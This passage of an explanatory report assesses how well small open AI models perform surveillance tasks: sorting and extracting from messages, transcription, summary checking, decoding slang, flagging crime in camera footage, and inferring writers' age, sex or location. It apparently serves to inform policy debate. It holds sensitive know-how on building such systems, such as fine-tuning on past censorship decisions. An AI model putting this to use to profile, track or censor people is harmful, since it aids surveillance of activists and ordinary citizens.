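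Models that fit on cheaper hardware have done worse. Mallya, Ferrari and colleagues (2025), in *From Online User Feedback to Requirements*, ran five open models with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters on a graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory. The models sorted app reviews by what the user was asking for and by which app quality the review discussed, such as usability. F1 averaged between about 0.47 and 0.68, depending on the task. In sorting by app quality, adding examples and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average only from 0.47 to 0.51. On HateMM, a benchmark of hateful content, the best 7-billion-parameter model in *Towards Training-free Multimodal Hate Localisation with Large Language Models* (2026) found 49 percent of the hateful items with a precision of 71 percent, compared with a precision of 82 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

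These smaller models are also older, so size explains only part of the difference. But the results suggest that an agency relying on instructions alone would want a model in the range Hilbig tested. Such a model appears good enough to sort messages by topic or by support for a named politician if a person checks the output.

### Why training on examples narrows the gap

Instructions to a model can include only what someone can put into words. An official who has censored posts for ten years may be unable to state the rule behind those decisions, and it may not be in the official policy either. A model fine-tuned on thousands of past decisions can still learn the rule. It can also be quite small, because it has only one task.

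Training a model for a specific task can matter a lot, as a study of censorship on Twitter shows. In *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing*, Yadav, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to predict which countries had blocked a tweet. They used English-language tweets from 2011 to 2020, some of them blocked in Germany, France, India, Turkey or Russia. Two models with 1 billion parameters scored about 93 out of 100. Given only instructions, GPT-4o was right 53 percent of the time, and the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B only 18 percent.

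The 40-point gap is approximate, because the researchers scored the trained models by F1 and the others by accuracy, and tested GPT-4o on a smaller sample. GPT-4o's accuracy also ranged from 80 percent for Turkey to 36 percent for France. The gap is mostly due to GPT-4o having seen none of the past decisions. This makes the result more worrying for surveillance, because a government that has been blocking posts for years already has the training data, and no AI company can withhold it.

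The amount of data still matters. One of the 1-billion-parameter models scored about 95 for Germany and France, which had more than 36,000 posts each, but about 86 for India and Russia, which had around 5,000. A much smaller model, BERT-Tiny, scored below 1 for both India and Russia.

Meher (2026), in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, found a similar pattern in the task of assigning reports of terrorist attacks to one or more of nine attack types. Meher trained a small model on 170,623 incidents from before 2017 and tested it on later ones, which is closer to real use than testing on a random sample from the same years. The table gives accuracy on 2,000 of the later incidents.

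| Model | How it learned the task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ConfliBERT (110 million parameters) | Trained on texts about conflict, then on labeled incidents | 79.7 percent |
| Confli-mBERT (under 200 million) | Trained on labeled incidents | 75.8 percent |
| ConflLlama (8 billion) | Trained on labeled incidents | 72.9 percent |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Instructions only | 65.9 percent |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Instructions only | 61.0 percent |
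| DeepSeek V3.2 | Instructions only | 56.5 percent |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Instructions only | 51.9 percent |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instructions only | 31.3 percent |
| Gemma 2 9B | Instructions only | 31.1 percent |

Fine-tuning mattered more than model size. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters got 73 percent right after fine-tuning, while one of the same size got 31 percent right without it. Training Confli-mBERT took about four hours on one data-center chip.

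The comparison favors the trained models, though. Meher gave the other models only a list of categories, without examples, and the commercial models were fast, inexpensive ones. A stronger model given a careful description of each category would presumably have done better.

Few agencies have 170,000 labeled examples, but they may need far fewer. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, measured how many a small specialized model needs to match a general one. They tested eight models on eight tasks, gradually increasing the number of labeled texts, and found that about 100 were enough on average. For six of the tasks, the table shows how many labeled texts a fine-tuned model of a little over 100 million parameters needed to match the best general model.

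| Task | Categories | Labels needed to match instructions alone | Labels needed to match instructions with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 2 | 350 | 9,000 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 2 | 4,250 | 5,000 |
| News topic | 4 | 40 | 300 |
| Type of question | 6 | 30 | 250 |
| What a user wants done | 7 | 30 | 50 |
| Encyclopedia topic | 14 | 40 | 50 |

Tasks with only two categories needed far more labels. This is inconvenient for surveillance, where the first task is often to decide whether a message is relevant. The same number of labels also gave better or worse models depending on which texts the researchers happened to use. To be fairly sure of getting the better result, a user would need two or three times as many labels on average.

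The general models in this comparison were GPT-4o mini and open models with up to 13 billion parameters. Matching a stronger model would probably take more examples, but a clerk could label a few thousand messages in a week or two. That is little extra work for any organization that already has people reading them.

The trained model can also be much smaller than the one it replaces. In *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a fine-tuned model with 134 million parameters reached a macro F1 of 0.85 on hate speech, compared with 0.89 for a model with 14 billion. The larger model's score comes from earlier work on data with a different share of hateful posts, so the true gap could be wider or narrower. The researchers used one modest graphics processor for all their work.

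### Rare categories

Fine-tuning helps least where there are few training examples. In Meher's full test set, bombings made up 36 percent of the incidents and hijackings 0.4 percent. Confli-mBERT found 13,780 of the 14,578 bombings but only 40 of the 154 hijackings. ConfliBERT, which was first trained on a large collection of writing about conflict, found 98. Meher gave each hijacking in the training data about 136 times the weight of a bombing, but this did not make up for having only 613 hijackings to train on.

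A large general model may have an advantage on rare types of attack, such as hijackings, because it doesn't need hundreds of examples to recognize them. On the 2,000-incident sample, Gemini 3 Flash was 10 points less accurate than Confli-mBERT but had a slightly higher macro F1, 0.602 against 0.580. Macro F1 counts rare categories as heavily as common ones, so Gemini must have done better than Confli-mBERT on some of the less common types.

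Both trained models raised few false alarms about the three rarest types of attack. ConfliBERT's false-positive rate for them was about 0.1 percent, and it found just over half the real cases. That performance would be useful for sorting a file of known attacks, but the false-positive rate is about 100 times too high for the search of 100 million people described earlier. An agency looking for attack preparations would also have far fewer than 613 past cases to train on. Small models therefore look sufficient for common events and clearly weaker for the rare ones that officials usually cite to justify surveillance.

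### Files about real families

Public datasets are tidier than the files agencies keep, so the Canadian child welfare study described earlier gives a better idea of how models perform on real records. Moon and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to classify 6,031 case notes from 100 cases by whether each note showed progress on a particular goal in the family's service plan. A researcher labeled all the notes for comparison.

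For cases that lasted less than five months, the model agreed with the researcher 80 percent of the time. It wrongly reported progress in 27 percent of the notes that showed none. For cases lasting roughly eight months to a year, agreement fell to 73 percent and the false-positive rate rose to 47 percent. The model missed about 14 percent of real progress regardless of the case's length.

These false-positive rates are far above the 1 percent used in the earlier population calculations. The researchers traced the errors to a few causes. Social workers use ordinary words in special ways, so when a goal mentioned a "safety plan", the model counted almost any reference to safety as a match. It did not recognize the initials of local hospitals or the legal form used for a psychiatric hold. Because the researchers had removed all names, it also attributed one parent's actions to the other.

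An agency watching its own targets would keep the names in the text, so the last problem should be less serious for it. Fine-tuning might teach a model the jargon. But some notes were so ambiguous that the researcher had to consult colleagues at the agency. In one case, a caseworker had reluctantly passed messages between two separated parents, and it was unclear whether this counted as the mediation in their plan. Neither a larger model nor more training would resolve this kind of ambiguity, because the goal is unclear.

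Because of mistakes like these, a family that wrongly appears to be making progress may lose help it needs, and a false report of contact between two activists could put both under closer watch. The model could help someone find notes worth reading, but it isn't accurate enough to treat its answer as a finding about a person.

### Putting names in the right fields

Extraction is harder than sorting in one respect, because the model has to return several items and put each in the right field. In the intercepted message from the first section, "Olmo" is a street and "Iván" is a person. If the model swaps them, the database entry is useless even though both words are correct.

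*Small Language Models for Smart Data Model Classification at the Edge* (Martella, Martella and colleagues, October 2026) tested 26 open models with up to 4 billion parameters on 228 data records from devices such as weather stations and waste containers. Each model had to pick the matching subject and record type from a list and return both in a fixed format. The smallest models often fail at this before their understanding of the text is tested.

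The two best models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, got about 80 percent right. Thirty of the records had no correct answer on the list, so the better of the two matched 188 of a possible 198. But Phi-3.5, with 3.8 billion parameters, produced unreadable output for 83 percent of the records, sometimes because it added text in other languages. One version of Gemma 3 gave the same answer, a waste container, for most of the records. Across all the models, 117 answers had the right subject and record type but swapped the two.

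Within one family of models, accuracy rose from 10 percent at 0.5 billion parameters to 40 percent at 1.5 billion and 80 percent at 3 billion. Hilbig's models, which had at least 14 billion parameters, returned unusable answers in only 0.06 percent of cases when they labeled one text at a time. Formatting therefore seems to be a problem mainly for very small models and for requests that bundle several texts.

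The device records are an easy test of understanding, because their field names often contain the answer. A simple program that counted matching words scored 82 percent and ran about 2,600 times faster than the best language model tested. Messages between people rarely contain such labels. The test included no large model, so it cannot show how far behind the small ones were.

A good model with 3 or 4 billion parameters can probably copy out an explicit name, place or time, especially after fine-tuning. Identifying the right Iván is harder, and the case notes show how easily a small model attributes an action to the wrong person.

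### Speech, translation and less common languages

All of these scores assume an accurate text. If an agency begins with a phone call, errors in the transcript come on top of errors in the analysis. The usual measure is the word error rate:

word error rate = (words replaced + words dropped + words added) / words actually spoken

The intercepted Spanish message has 24 words, so writing "Juan" for "Iván" gives a word error rate of only about 4 percent, even though it names the wrong person. Leaving out one "la" gives the same rate but loses no information.

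Speech software with a low average error rate can therefore still get the important words wrong. An analyst needs five words from this message to know who is meeting, when and where: Marta, Iván, Thursday, Olmo and seven. If each word has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, all five will be correct 77 percent of the time. At 20 percent, this falls to 33 percent. In practice, speech software tends to make more errors on names than on common words, because names appear less often in its training data.

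Sorting tolerates more errors. The words for "meeting" and "banners" are enough to label the message a planned gathering, so an analyst could still use a transcript with many errors to choose which recordings to play. Open-weight speech recognition has been available for years, and OpenAI's Whisper runs on an ordinary graphics card. But telephone calls are harder to transcribe than clear studio speech because the sound is poorer and people talk over one another, so a model's score on audiobooks would not show whether it was good enough for intercepted calls.

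An agency can sometimes sort text in other languages without translating it first. In Hilbig's tests, laptop models had the highest scores on Spanish tweets about protests (0.89), Greek campaign speeches (0.92) and the Italian manifestos. These are European languages with plenty of written material for models to learn from. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) tested hate speech detection in Southeast Asian languages. Most models did well in Vietnamese and Indonesian, but several open ones did poorly in Tamil and Tagalog.

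Fine-tuning on social media posts improved precision for all the open models in those tests, so a government with labeled posts in a local language could probably make up some of the difference. A foreign agency is less likely to have such posts, or staff who can label them. The evidence on censored tweets is of little help with local languages because all the tweets were in English, even those that Turkey and Russia had blocked.

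How good a machine translation must be depends on its use. An analyst who only needs to decide whether to pass a message to a linguist can tolerate clumsy wording if the names and general meaning are right. An agency that acts directly on the translation needs much better quality, and would need to test translation on the dialect and kind of conversation it collects.

### Summaries and the programs that check them

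A summary can go wrong by leaving something out or by adding something false. A false detail is usually more dangerous, because the summary still reads well and a busy analyst has no reason to look further.

Mallya and colleagues included a task close to summarizing, in which their five small models turned 90 app reviews into a document listing what users wanted from the software. A researcher scored the results for qualities such as completeness, clarity and whether the model had made up any requirements, and the average was about 3 out of 5. The test shows that small models can produce a usable draft, but with only one person scoring and no large model for comparison, it does not reliably measure how often they make up requirements.

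An agency might try to catch errors with a second small program. In June 2026, Faujdar and Kadvani's *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* tested several such checkers on a laptop, using 2,000 answers, 2,000 lines of dialogue and 2,000 summaries. About half of each set contained false or unsupported statements, which ChatGPT had written on purpose for an earlier benchmark.

The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a checker gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen false text than to a randomly chosen accurate one, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing. The best checker reached an AUC of 0.87 on answers and 0.75 on dialogue. On summaries, all the checkers scored between 0.47 and 0.57.

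Faujdar and Kadvani then asked whether their own setup was to blame. To save time, they had given the main checker only the first 800 characters of each source document, while the typical document ran to about 3,500. The checker could not confirm a statement about the fifth paragraph if it had seen only the first. They repeated the test with the same checker and different amounts of the source:

| What the checker compared the summary with | AUC |
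|---|---|
| First 400 characters | 0.51 |
| First 800 characters (original setup) | 0.57 |
| First 1,600 characters | 0.63 |
| First 3,200 characters | 0.58 |
| The whole document, in pieces of 800 characters | 0.68 |

The score fell again at 3,200 characters because the text was longer than the checker was designed to handle. Splitting the document into pieces avoided this but took about 20 times as much computing. At the measured speeds, a laptop would need around five seconds for each summary.

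So the setup caused much of the failure, but not all of it. Even the improved checker ranked a false summary above an accurate one about a third of the time. The false summaries were mostly accurate, with small details changed, the sort of error that would move Iván's meeting from Thursday to Tuesday. Because ChatGPT wrote the errors deliberately, the test measures only how well the checkers detect them, not how often a small model would make them when summarizing a week of calls.

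A small model is probably good enough now for an analyst who uses summaries to choose which conversations to open, because the analyst can correct the summary against the original. If the agency keeps only the summaries, small invented details become permanent, and checkers that take little compute would miss many of them.

### Slang, codes and veiled hostility

Most test collections consist of people saying what they mean. People who think someone may be watching often write differently.

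Chinese-speaking customers have developed a way to leave bad Google Maps reviews that restaurant owners can't read. One wrote "newspaper eat", the literal translation of *bao chi*, which sounds like *bu hao chi* ("not tasty") said quickly. In *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, Wan, Li and Huang (2026) collected 7,744 reviews, 900 of them coded, and tested whether five models could find the coded ones.

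| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

This gap is much larger than in ordinary sorting, partly because the two small models are a generation older than the others. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored highest. It is an open-weight model but too large for a workstation, so it is an option mainly for large agencies. Coded reviews were far more common in the test than among restaurant reviews in general, where Wan and colleagues found 19 in 5,391. Precision in everyday use would therefore be much lower.

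Large models have trouble with English too. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky. In 45 percent of the posts, users had disguised their language, for example by misspelling words, replacing them with emoji or using a harmless term for a sensitive one. GPT-5.4 had a macro F1 of 0.77 with basic instructions and four examples. When the researchers added a description of 11 ways in which people disguise meaning, its score rose to 0.84. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 reached 0.83 and 0.82.

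Finding the disguised words was harder than noticing that a post contained some. Even with the longer instructions, GPT-5.4 located only 62 percent of them. This figure matters more for surveillance, because knowing which word to look into is much more useful than knowing only that a message contains a code.

The same tests point to a weakness in fine-tuning. Firoozfar and colleagues also trained two simple word-based classifiers, never splitting posts collected with the same keyword between training and testing. Their macro F1 was only about 0.67. A fine-tuned language model would probably do better, since these classifiers were much cruder. But any model trained on old code words has to handle new ones, because people tend to change their codes once outsiders learn them.

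Hostility can also be hidden without any code, by making it sound reasonable. Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026), in *SoftHateBench*, started with 4,745 openly hateful posts and used a language model to rewrite the same views as arguments about safety or tradition. They then made further versions that avoided naming the group or softened the hostility. This table gives the share of posts that each model flagged as hateful:

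| Model | Openly hateful | Rewritten as an argument | Most veiled version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97 percent | 74 percent | 42 percent |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95 percent | 65 percent | 30 percent |
| Qwen3 4B | 94 percent | 73 percent | 23 percent |
| GPT-5 mini | 92 percent | 70 percent | 50 percent |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83 percent | 36 percent | 25 percent |

The small models were ahead on open hatred, but the test included no harmless posts, so a model could score well by flagging nearly everything. The drop in scores as the hatred became more veiled is more informative, and it affected large and small models alike. Part of that drop may reflect the posts themselves, since three people who reviewed a sample could make out a hostile message in only 64 percent of the most veiled versions.

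Su and colleagues then added the unstated step in the argument, for example that the group in question harms the community. With that addition, Qwen3 4B flagged 92 percent of the most veiled posts, up from 23 percent. The added sentence nearly gives the answer away, so the result doesn't fairly measure what the model could do alone. But it suggests that a small model can recognize a hostile conclusion once it has the missing step. If an agency gave the model a person's earlier messages, those might sometimes supply that step.

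Small models therefore work best on messages from people who write openly. A group planning violence has good reason to use codes and keep changing them. Someone complaining to a friend about the government or arranging a lawful protest usually has no such reason, so a small model running on a laptop would find their messages much more easily than the group's.

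## Tests on camera footage

Small vision-language models are good at identifying what is happening in a short clip. With some training, they can also distinguish clips of crime from ordinary ones about as well as older systems built for that task. They are poor at identifying when something happened in a long recording, and the open models in one large test did little better than chance at predicting whether a pedestrian was about to cross the road. Most of the evidence comes from a single collection of crime videos, so it is a weak guide to how many false alarms a live camera would produce.

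### Detecting objects and describing scenes

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in a frame and gives it a label, such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score. Tracking software then links the boxes from frame to frame, so that a person keeps the same ID number while crossing the view. Detectors are small and fast, but most can assign only the labels they were trained on. A typical detector would return two "person" boxes for two people carrying a rolled banner, and perhaps no box for the banner.

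A vision-language model can describe the whole scene and answer questions that nobody planned for when installing the camera. This matters most for searching old footage. *ForeSea* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system built at the chip company Qualcomm. A user can submit a photograph with a question, such as whether the person in it rode a bike, and the system returns a time and a short clip. With detection and tracking alone, an officer would have to watch the matching footage to find out.

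The two kinds of software work better together. Park and colleagues used a tracker to pick out the stretches of video with people in them, and passed only the three best matches to a model with 7 billion parameters. This raised the model's accuracy from 50 to 61 percent on questions about finding a particular person. *GridVAD* (Eltahir, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) also pairs the two, because vision-language models alone tend to alternate between missing events and raising false alarms.

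### Telling crime from ordinary activity

*Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* (Borodin, Kondrashov and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on UCF-Crime, a public collection of 1,900 surveillance videos. Half the videos are normal, and the other half show one of 13 kinds of incident, from shoplifting to explosions. Each model received up to 32 frames from a video and had to determine whether the video showed anything abnormal or criminal.

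The researchers prompted the models in four ways: with a short instruction, a fuller definition of the task, labeled examples, and a request to reason step by step. They also fine-tuned the three smallest models on the 1,610 videos outside the test set, which took about 40 hours per model on a server.

The table shows the best result for each of five untrained models, then one fine-tuned model and three older systems. PEL4VAD learned from labeled surveillance videos. LAVAD has one model write captions and another score them. VERA gives a vision-language model a set of questions refined on earlier videos. The false-positive rates follow from the published precision and recall.

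| System | Crime videos found | Normal videos wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 79 percent | 18 percent |
| InternVL3 2B | 34 percent | 8 percent |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 75 percent | 13 percent |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 87 percent | 6 percent |
| InternVL3 8B | 77 percent | 4 percent |
| InternVL3 2B, fine-tuned | 86 percent | 2 percent |
| PEL4VAD | 89 percent | 15 percent |
| LAVAD | 76 percent | 21 percent |
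| VERA | 98 percent | 67 percent |

Fine-tuning had the largest effect on the smallest model, InternVL3 2B. Given the same definition of the task, the model found 11 percent of the crime videos before fine-tuning and 86 percent after. It took about 2.8 seconds per video on a workstation with two mid-range graphics cards.

Borodin and colleagues also published confusion matrices, which count right and wrong answers separately for normal and criminal videos. The fine-tuned model missed 20 crimes and raised two false alarms, while PEL4VAD missed 15 crimes and raised 22 false alarms. A guard with hundreds of screens would probably prefer the fine-tuned model, but someone who considers a missed attack much worse than a false alarm might choose PEL4VAD. VERA missed three crimes but flagged 100 of the 150 normal videos.

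The fine-tuned model's lead is less certain than it looks. It was scored on 252 test videos, while the older systems were scored on all 290, and the 38 missing videos are all normal. In the worst case, with all 38 wrongly flagged, the model's accuracy would fall from 91 to 79 percent, below PEL4VAD's 87 percent. The researchers also set aside no separate videos for choosing the prompt wording, and the model was only 67 percent accurate when asked to reason step by step.

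Before fine-tuning, longer instructions usually made the models miss more crimes. Qwen2.5-VL 7B found 87 percent of the crimes with the short instruction but 30 percent when given examples. Borodin and colleagues conclude that long instructions overwhelm small models. But the two longest versions told the models to flag only six kinds of event, which did not include theft, robbery or burglary, so a model that followed them correctly would have missed many of the test crimes.

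Some failures had little to do with vision. With one set of instructions, Video-LLaVA 7B was right less than 2 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. It probably failed to answer in the required form.

### One question per frame

*VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026) ran a test closer to an investigator's search. It took one frame per second from 950 UCF-Crime videos, about 34 hours in all, and asked four models with roughly 7 billion parameters whether each frame showed a particular crime. The models had no extra training and judged every frame separately. Two of the researchers work for the Italian security company CY4GATE.

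Since UCF-Crime labels whole videos, the researchers checked 5,909 frames by hand to see which showed the crime. As a control, they searched each of 50 normal videos for all 13 crimes, using three wordings of the question.

| Model | Crime videos with any flag | Relevant frames flagged | Irrelevant frames flagged | Control searches with a false flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 67 percent | 25 percent | 6 percent | 2 percent |
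| LLaVA-1.5 | 74 percent | 41 percent | 18 percent | 10 percent |
| DeepSeek-VL | 96 percent | 78 percent | 55 percent | 39 percent |
| InstructBLIP | 99 percent | 95 percent | 82 percent | 62 percent |

InstructBLIP flagged something in nearly every crime video because it flagged almost everything. Qwen2.5-VL was much more selective but missed three-quarters of the relevant frames. That could still be good enough for a search, since an officer needs only one correct frame to find the right part of a video. But the first column overstates how often such a search would work, because it counts a video as a success even if the only flagged frame is the wrong one.

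Results also varied by crime. Qwen2.5-VL flagged at least one frame in 87 percent of the videos of fights and robberies, but in only 23 percent of the shooting videos. A gunshot is brief, so sampling one frame per second can easily miss it.

Qwen2.5-VL wrongly flagged about 6 percent of the irrelevant frames in crime videos but only 0.07 percent of frames in normal videos. The frames just before or after a robbery presumably look more like a robbery than an empty corridor does. A false-positive rate measured on quiet footage may therefore be far below the rate in a busy shop or on a street after a football match.

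All four models ran on one workstation with a high-end consumer graphics card and used about 17 gigabytes of its memory. Qwen2.5-VL took 0.145 seconds per frame. At Patel's rate of one frame every ten seconds, the workstation could check footage from nearly 70 cameras for one crime, or from about five cameras for all 13.

Cavasin and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-VL cut review time by more than 85 percent. They compared the computer's processing time with the length of the video and did not time any reviewers. InstructBLIP scored higher on this measure, at 91 percent, although an officer using it would still have to look at 83 percent of the frames.

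The researchers also proposed a way to rank models without labeled frames:

score = coverage + time saved − ½ × share of frames flagged − overactivity penalty

Coverage is the share of crime videos with at least one flag. The penalty rises when a model flags a large share of a video's frames, and becomes a bonus of up to 0.5 when the model flags very few. The score does not depend on whether the flags are correct. Qwen2.5-VL came first with 1.60 and LLaVA-1.5 second with 1.19. A program that ran as fast as Qwen2.5-VL and answered no to every question would score 1.35 and take second place.

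Across the four models, the better the score, the lower the false-positive rate on the hand-checked frames and the smaller the share of relevant frames found. The score therefore favors models that raise few false alarms, which might suit a police force with little staff but not an agency looking for a kidnapper.

### Open and closed models on the same videos

On general video questions, small open models score modestly below the best closed ones. *ChineseVideoBench* (2025) tested both on the same Chinese videos. Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 77.9 percent, while the open InternVL3 scored 75.2 percent with 38 billion parameters and 71.2 percent with 8 billion.

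The gap was much wider on questions that required several steps of reasoning. In *SciVideoBench* (2025), which uses videos of scientific work, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.3 percent and the best open model scored 38.8 percent, even though it had 78 billion parameters. Neither test used surveillance footage. Deciding whether a clip shows a fight is probably closer to the general questions, and working out how a theft was organized is closer to the scientific ones.

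Small models have improved since these tests. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), written by the model's developers, their 8-billion-parameter model performs about as well on video as their previous 72-billion-parameter model. *S1Arena-MM* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tested 33 open models on 500 questions about UCF-Crime videos. Scores rose from 41 percent for a model with 0.8 billion parameters to 71 percent for one with 4 billion. The best model, with 27 billion, scored 77 percent. It was a version of Qwen3.8-27B trained to make quick decisions, and the original scored 55 percent. Beyond about 4 billion parameters, training seems to matter more than size for this task.

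A closed model can also do badly on surveillance footage. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* (Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, on clips of one to three seconds. With general instructions, the model hardly ever raised a false alarm but usually missed more than 80 percent of the abnormal clips. Naming the events to look for helped considerably. With one set of instructions, it found 40 percent of the abnormal one-second clips, up from 5 percent.

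*Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls this tendency "normality bias" and links it to training data in which ordinary, safe scenes are far more common than crimes. The results for InternVL3 2B suggest that an agency can reduce the bias by fine-tuning an open model on its own footage.

### Intentions and long recordings

In tests by Lin and colleagues, models were much better at describing an action than at predicting one. A general model with 4 billion parameters picked the main action in a short clip from a list of candidates 97 percent of the time. In kitchen videos, the best of the 33 models predicted a person's next action correctly 71 percent of the time. On the yes-or-no question of whether a pedestrian would start crossing the road within two seconds, no model was right more than 61 percent of the time. Judging whether someone outside an embassy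 is waiting for a friend or planning an attack is surely harder, because the picture may contain no evidence either way.

Models also have trouble locating events in time. Park and colleagues wrote 1,041 questions about UCF-Crime videos and asked models for both an answer and the period that supported it. They scored the period by its overlap with the correct one:

overlap score = time in both periods / time in either period

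If a fight lasts from 10:00 to 10:10 and the model places it between 10:05 and 10:15, the two intervals share 5 of the 15 minutes they cover, so the overlap score is 33 percent. The best model without a search system answered 65 percent of the questions correctly, but its average overlap score was 13 percent. Adding the tracker and search step barely changed either figure overall. A model with 72 billion parameters did no better than the best models with 7 billion.

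The same study is relevant to whether an agency could delete its footage and keep only written notes. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 65 percent with the video to 52 percent with captions it had written itself. With captions written by people, it reached 83 percent. The questions were based on those human captions, which gave them an advantage, but the drop from 65 to 52 percent shows that the model's own captions left out details it could have seen in the video.

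These videos lasted six minutes on average and 35 minutes at most, so the results do not show whether a model could follow someone through a day of recordings. A frontier model can fail even at much shorter tasks. *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding* (2026) tested whether models could keep track of changes such as the rolls of a die. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the task perfectly from a written account of the moves, but it did little better than chance from video, and its results got worse as the videos got longer. Restricting access to such a model would not have denied anyone a working tool for following events on video.

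### Why live cameras are harder

The four studies by Borodin, Cavasin, Park, Lin and their colleagues all use videos from UCF-Crime, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had used a different collection. The videos are also public, so some models may have seen them in training.

About half the test videos show a crime, but a live camera may record none for months. A day of footage from one camera makes 720 two-minute clips. At the fine-tuned model's false-positive rate of 1.8 percent, about 13 of those would be false alarms. That rate is based on only two mistakes in 112 normal videos, so the true daily number per camera could be anywhere from about 2 to 45. A shop owner with one camera might put up with that, but a control room with 1,000 cameras would get thousands a day.

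Whether an action is suspicious also depends on where it happens. Yao and colleagues give the example of running, which is normal in a park but not in a restricted area. They also point out that many video tests use trimmed or staged clips with a clear view, while real cameras record small, blurred figures who block one another. An actor staging a theft performs it for the camera, with a visible beginning and end, but a real thief may have their back to the lens.

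Borodin and colleagues did not test whether the system could resist attempts to fool it, recognize the same person again, or combine footage from several cameras. An agency would need at least the last two abilities to follow a protester home.

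## Tests of inferring traits and linking accounts

An agency usually has to combine small clues from many messages to identify a person from their writing, and stronger models should have their clearest advantage here. The advantage is modest for guessing traits such as age or occupation, because a leading model from 2024 already did this well and small open models have kept improving. Linking a pseudonymous account to a named person depends more on strong reasoning, at least for users who can't accept many mistakes. The newest closed models are far better at naming a writer from a single text than the one open model that researchers tested alongside them.

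### Guessing traits from ordinary writing

Attribute inference means guessing something about a writer, such as age, home town or occupation, from text that doesn't state it. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset. The writer complains about traffic near the Industrial Area roundabout and says the mall was crowded before Maghrib, the Muslim sunset prayer. The writer also mentions paying 28 for snacks and karak, a spiced milk tea, and watching the opening of the 2010 Asian Games after school. The researchers infer that the writer is a Muslim man in Qatar, aged about 28 to 33.

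The location is a solid inference, since the Industrial Area is a district of Doha and the price fits the local currency. The other inferences are weaker, because anyone living in Doha might use the prayer to mark the time of day, and the only evidence that the writer is a man is that men buy more roadside tea. The age is also slightly off, since the researchers suppose that the writer was 10 to 15 in 2010, which means 26 to 31 in 2026.

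Makhlouf and colleagues ran ten open models on their own hardware and tested them on 525 synthetic conversations. Overall accuracy ranged from 37 to 73 percent. On average, the models got the writer's sex right 87 percent of the time, and none scored below 75 percent. The average for age was only 39 percent, partly because there are many more possible answers.

Other tests report higher figures but score answers more generously. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) counted an age range as correct if it contained the true age. They compared three ways of using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to infer eight traits of invented people, and all three were right 87 to 89 percent of the time. They also ran tests on 208 real Reddit users who had displayed their age or sex on the site. The simplest method, which gave the model a user's comments and asked for a profile, was right 92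 percent of the time, although seven users had written too much for it to handle.

A few posts were often enough to infer a trait. On Reddit, the posts that Khan and colleagues' system cited as evidence typically made up about 3 percent of a user's history. From those posts alone, GPT-4o got 52 percent of the traits right, compared with 7.5 percent from the same number of random posts. An agency that has the right few posts therefore might not need the rest of what a person has written.

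GPT-4o is no longer a frontier model, so this level of trait inference doesn't require one. Whether open models match it depends on the model and on how specific the answer has to be. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) tested how well four models could infer people's occupations and interests from 50 tweets per person. DeepSeek did about as well as GPT-4o on broad categories, and both did worse on narrow ones. Google's Gemini did best throughout, while Llama was consistently behind.

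Model refusals offer little protection against inferring traits from text. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* that requests for a writer's age or location look harmless and don't trigger a model's safeguards. Their defense rewrites revealing words and adds a short string of text that makes the model refuse. It cut open models' accuracy at inferring traits from around 50 percent to below 5 percent, but people would have to apply it before posting, and the model refuses only while the added text stays in place.

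Strong models also make mistakes when people don't write as expected. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on writing whose style did not fit the writer's age. The models misjudged ages, and their stated confidence did not reliably indicate whether they were right. In most collections of real text, older writers tend to write more formally, so a model can score well by relying on that stereotype. An agency that used the same model to look for unusual people would get less accurate results than the model's average score.

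### Why a newer small model can beat an older large one

In the tests by Makhlouf and colleagues, Google's Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters beat Alibaba's Qwen3 with 14 billion, and Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion did worse than some smaller models. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and probably did poorly because developers now train small models on far more text. Llama 2 was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, compared with about 36 trillion for Qwen3. Training on more text gives a model more chances to learn details such as the popularity of karak in the Gulf.

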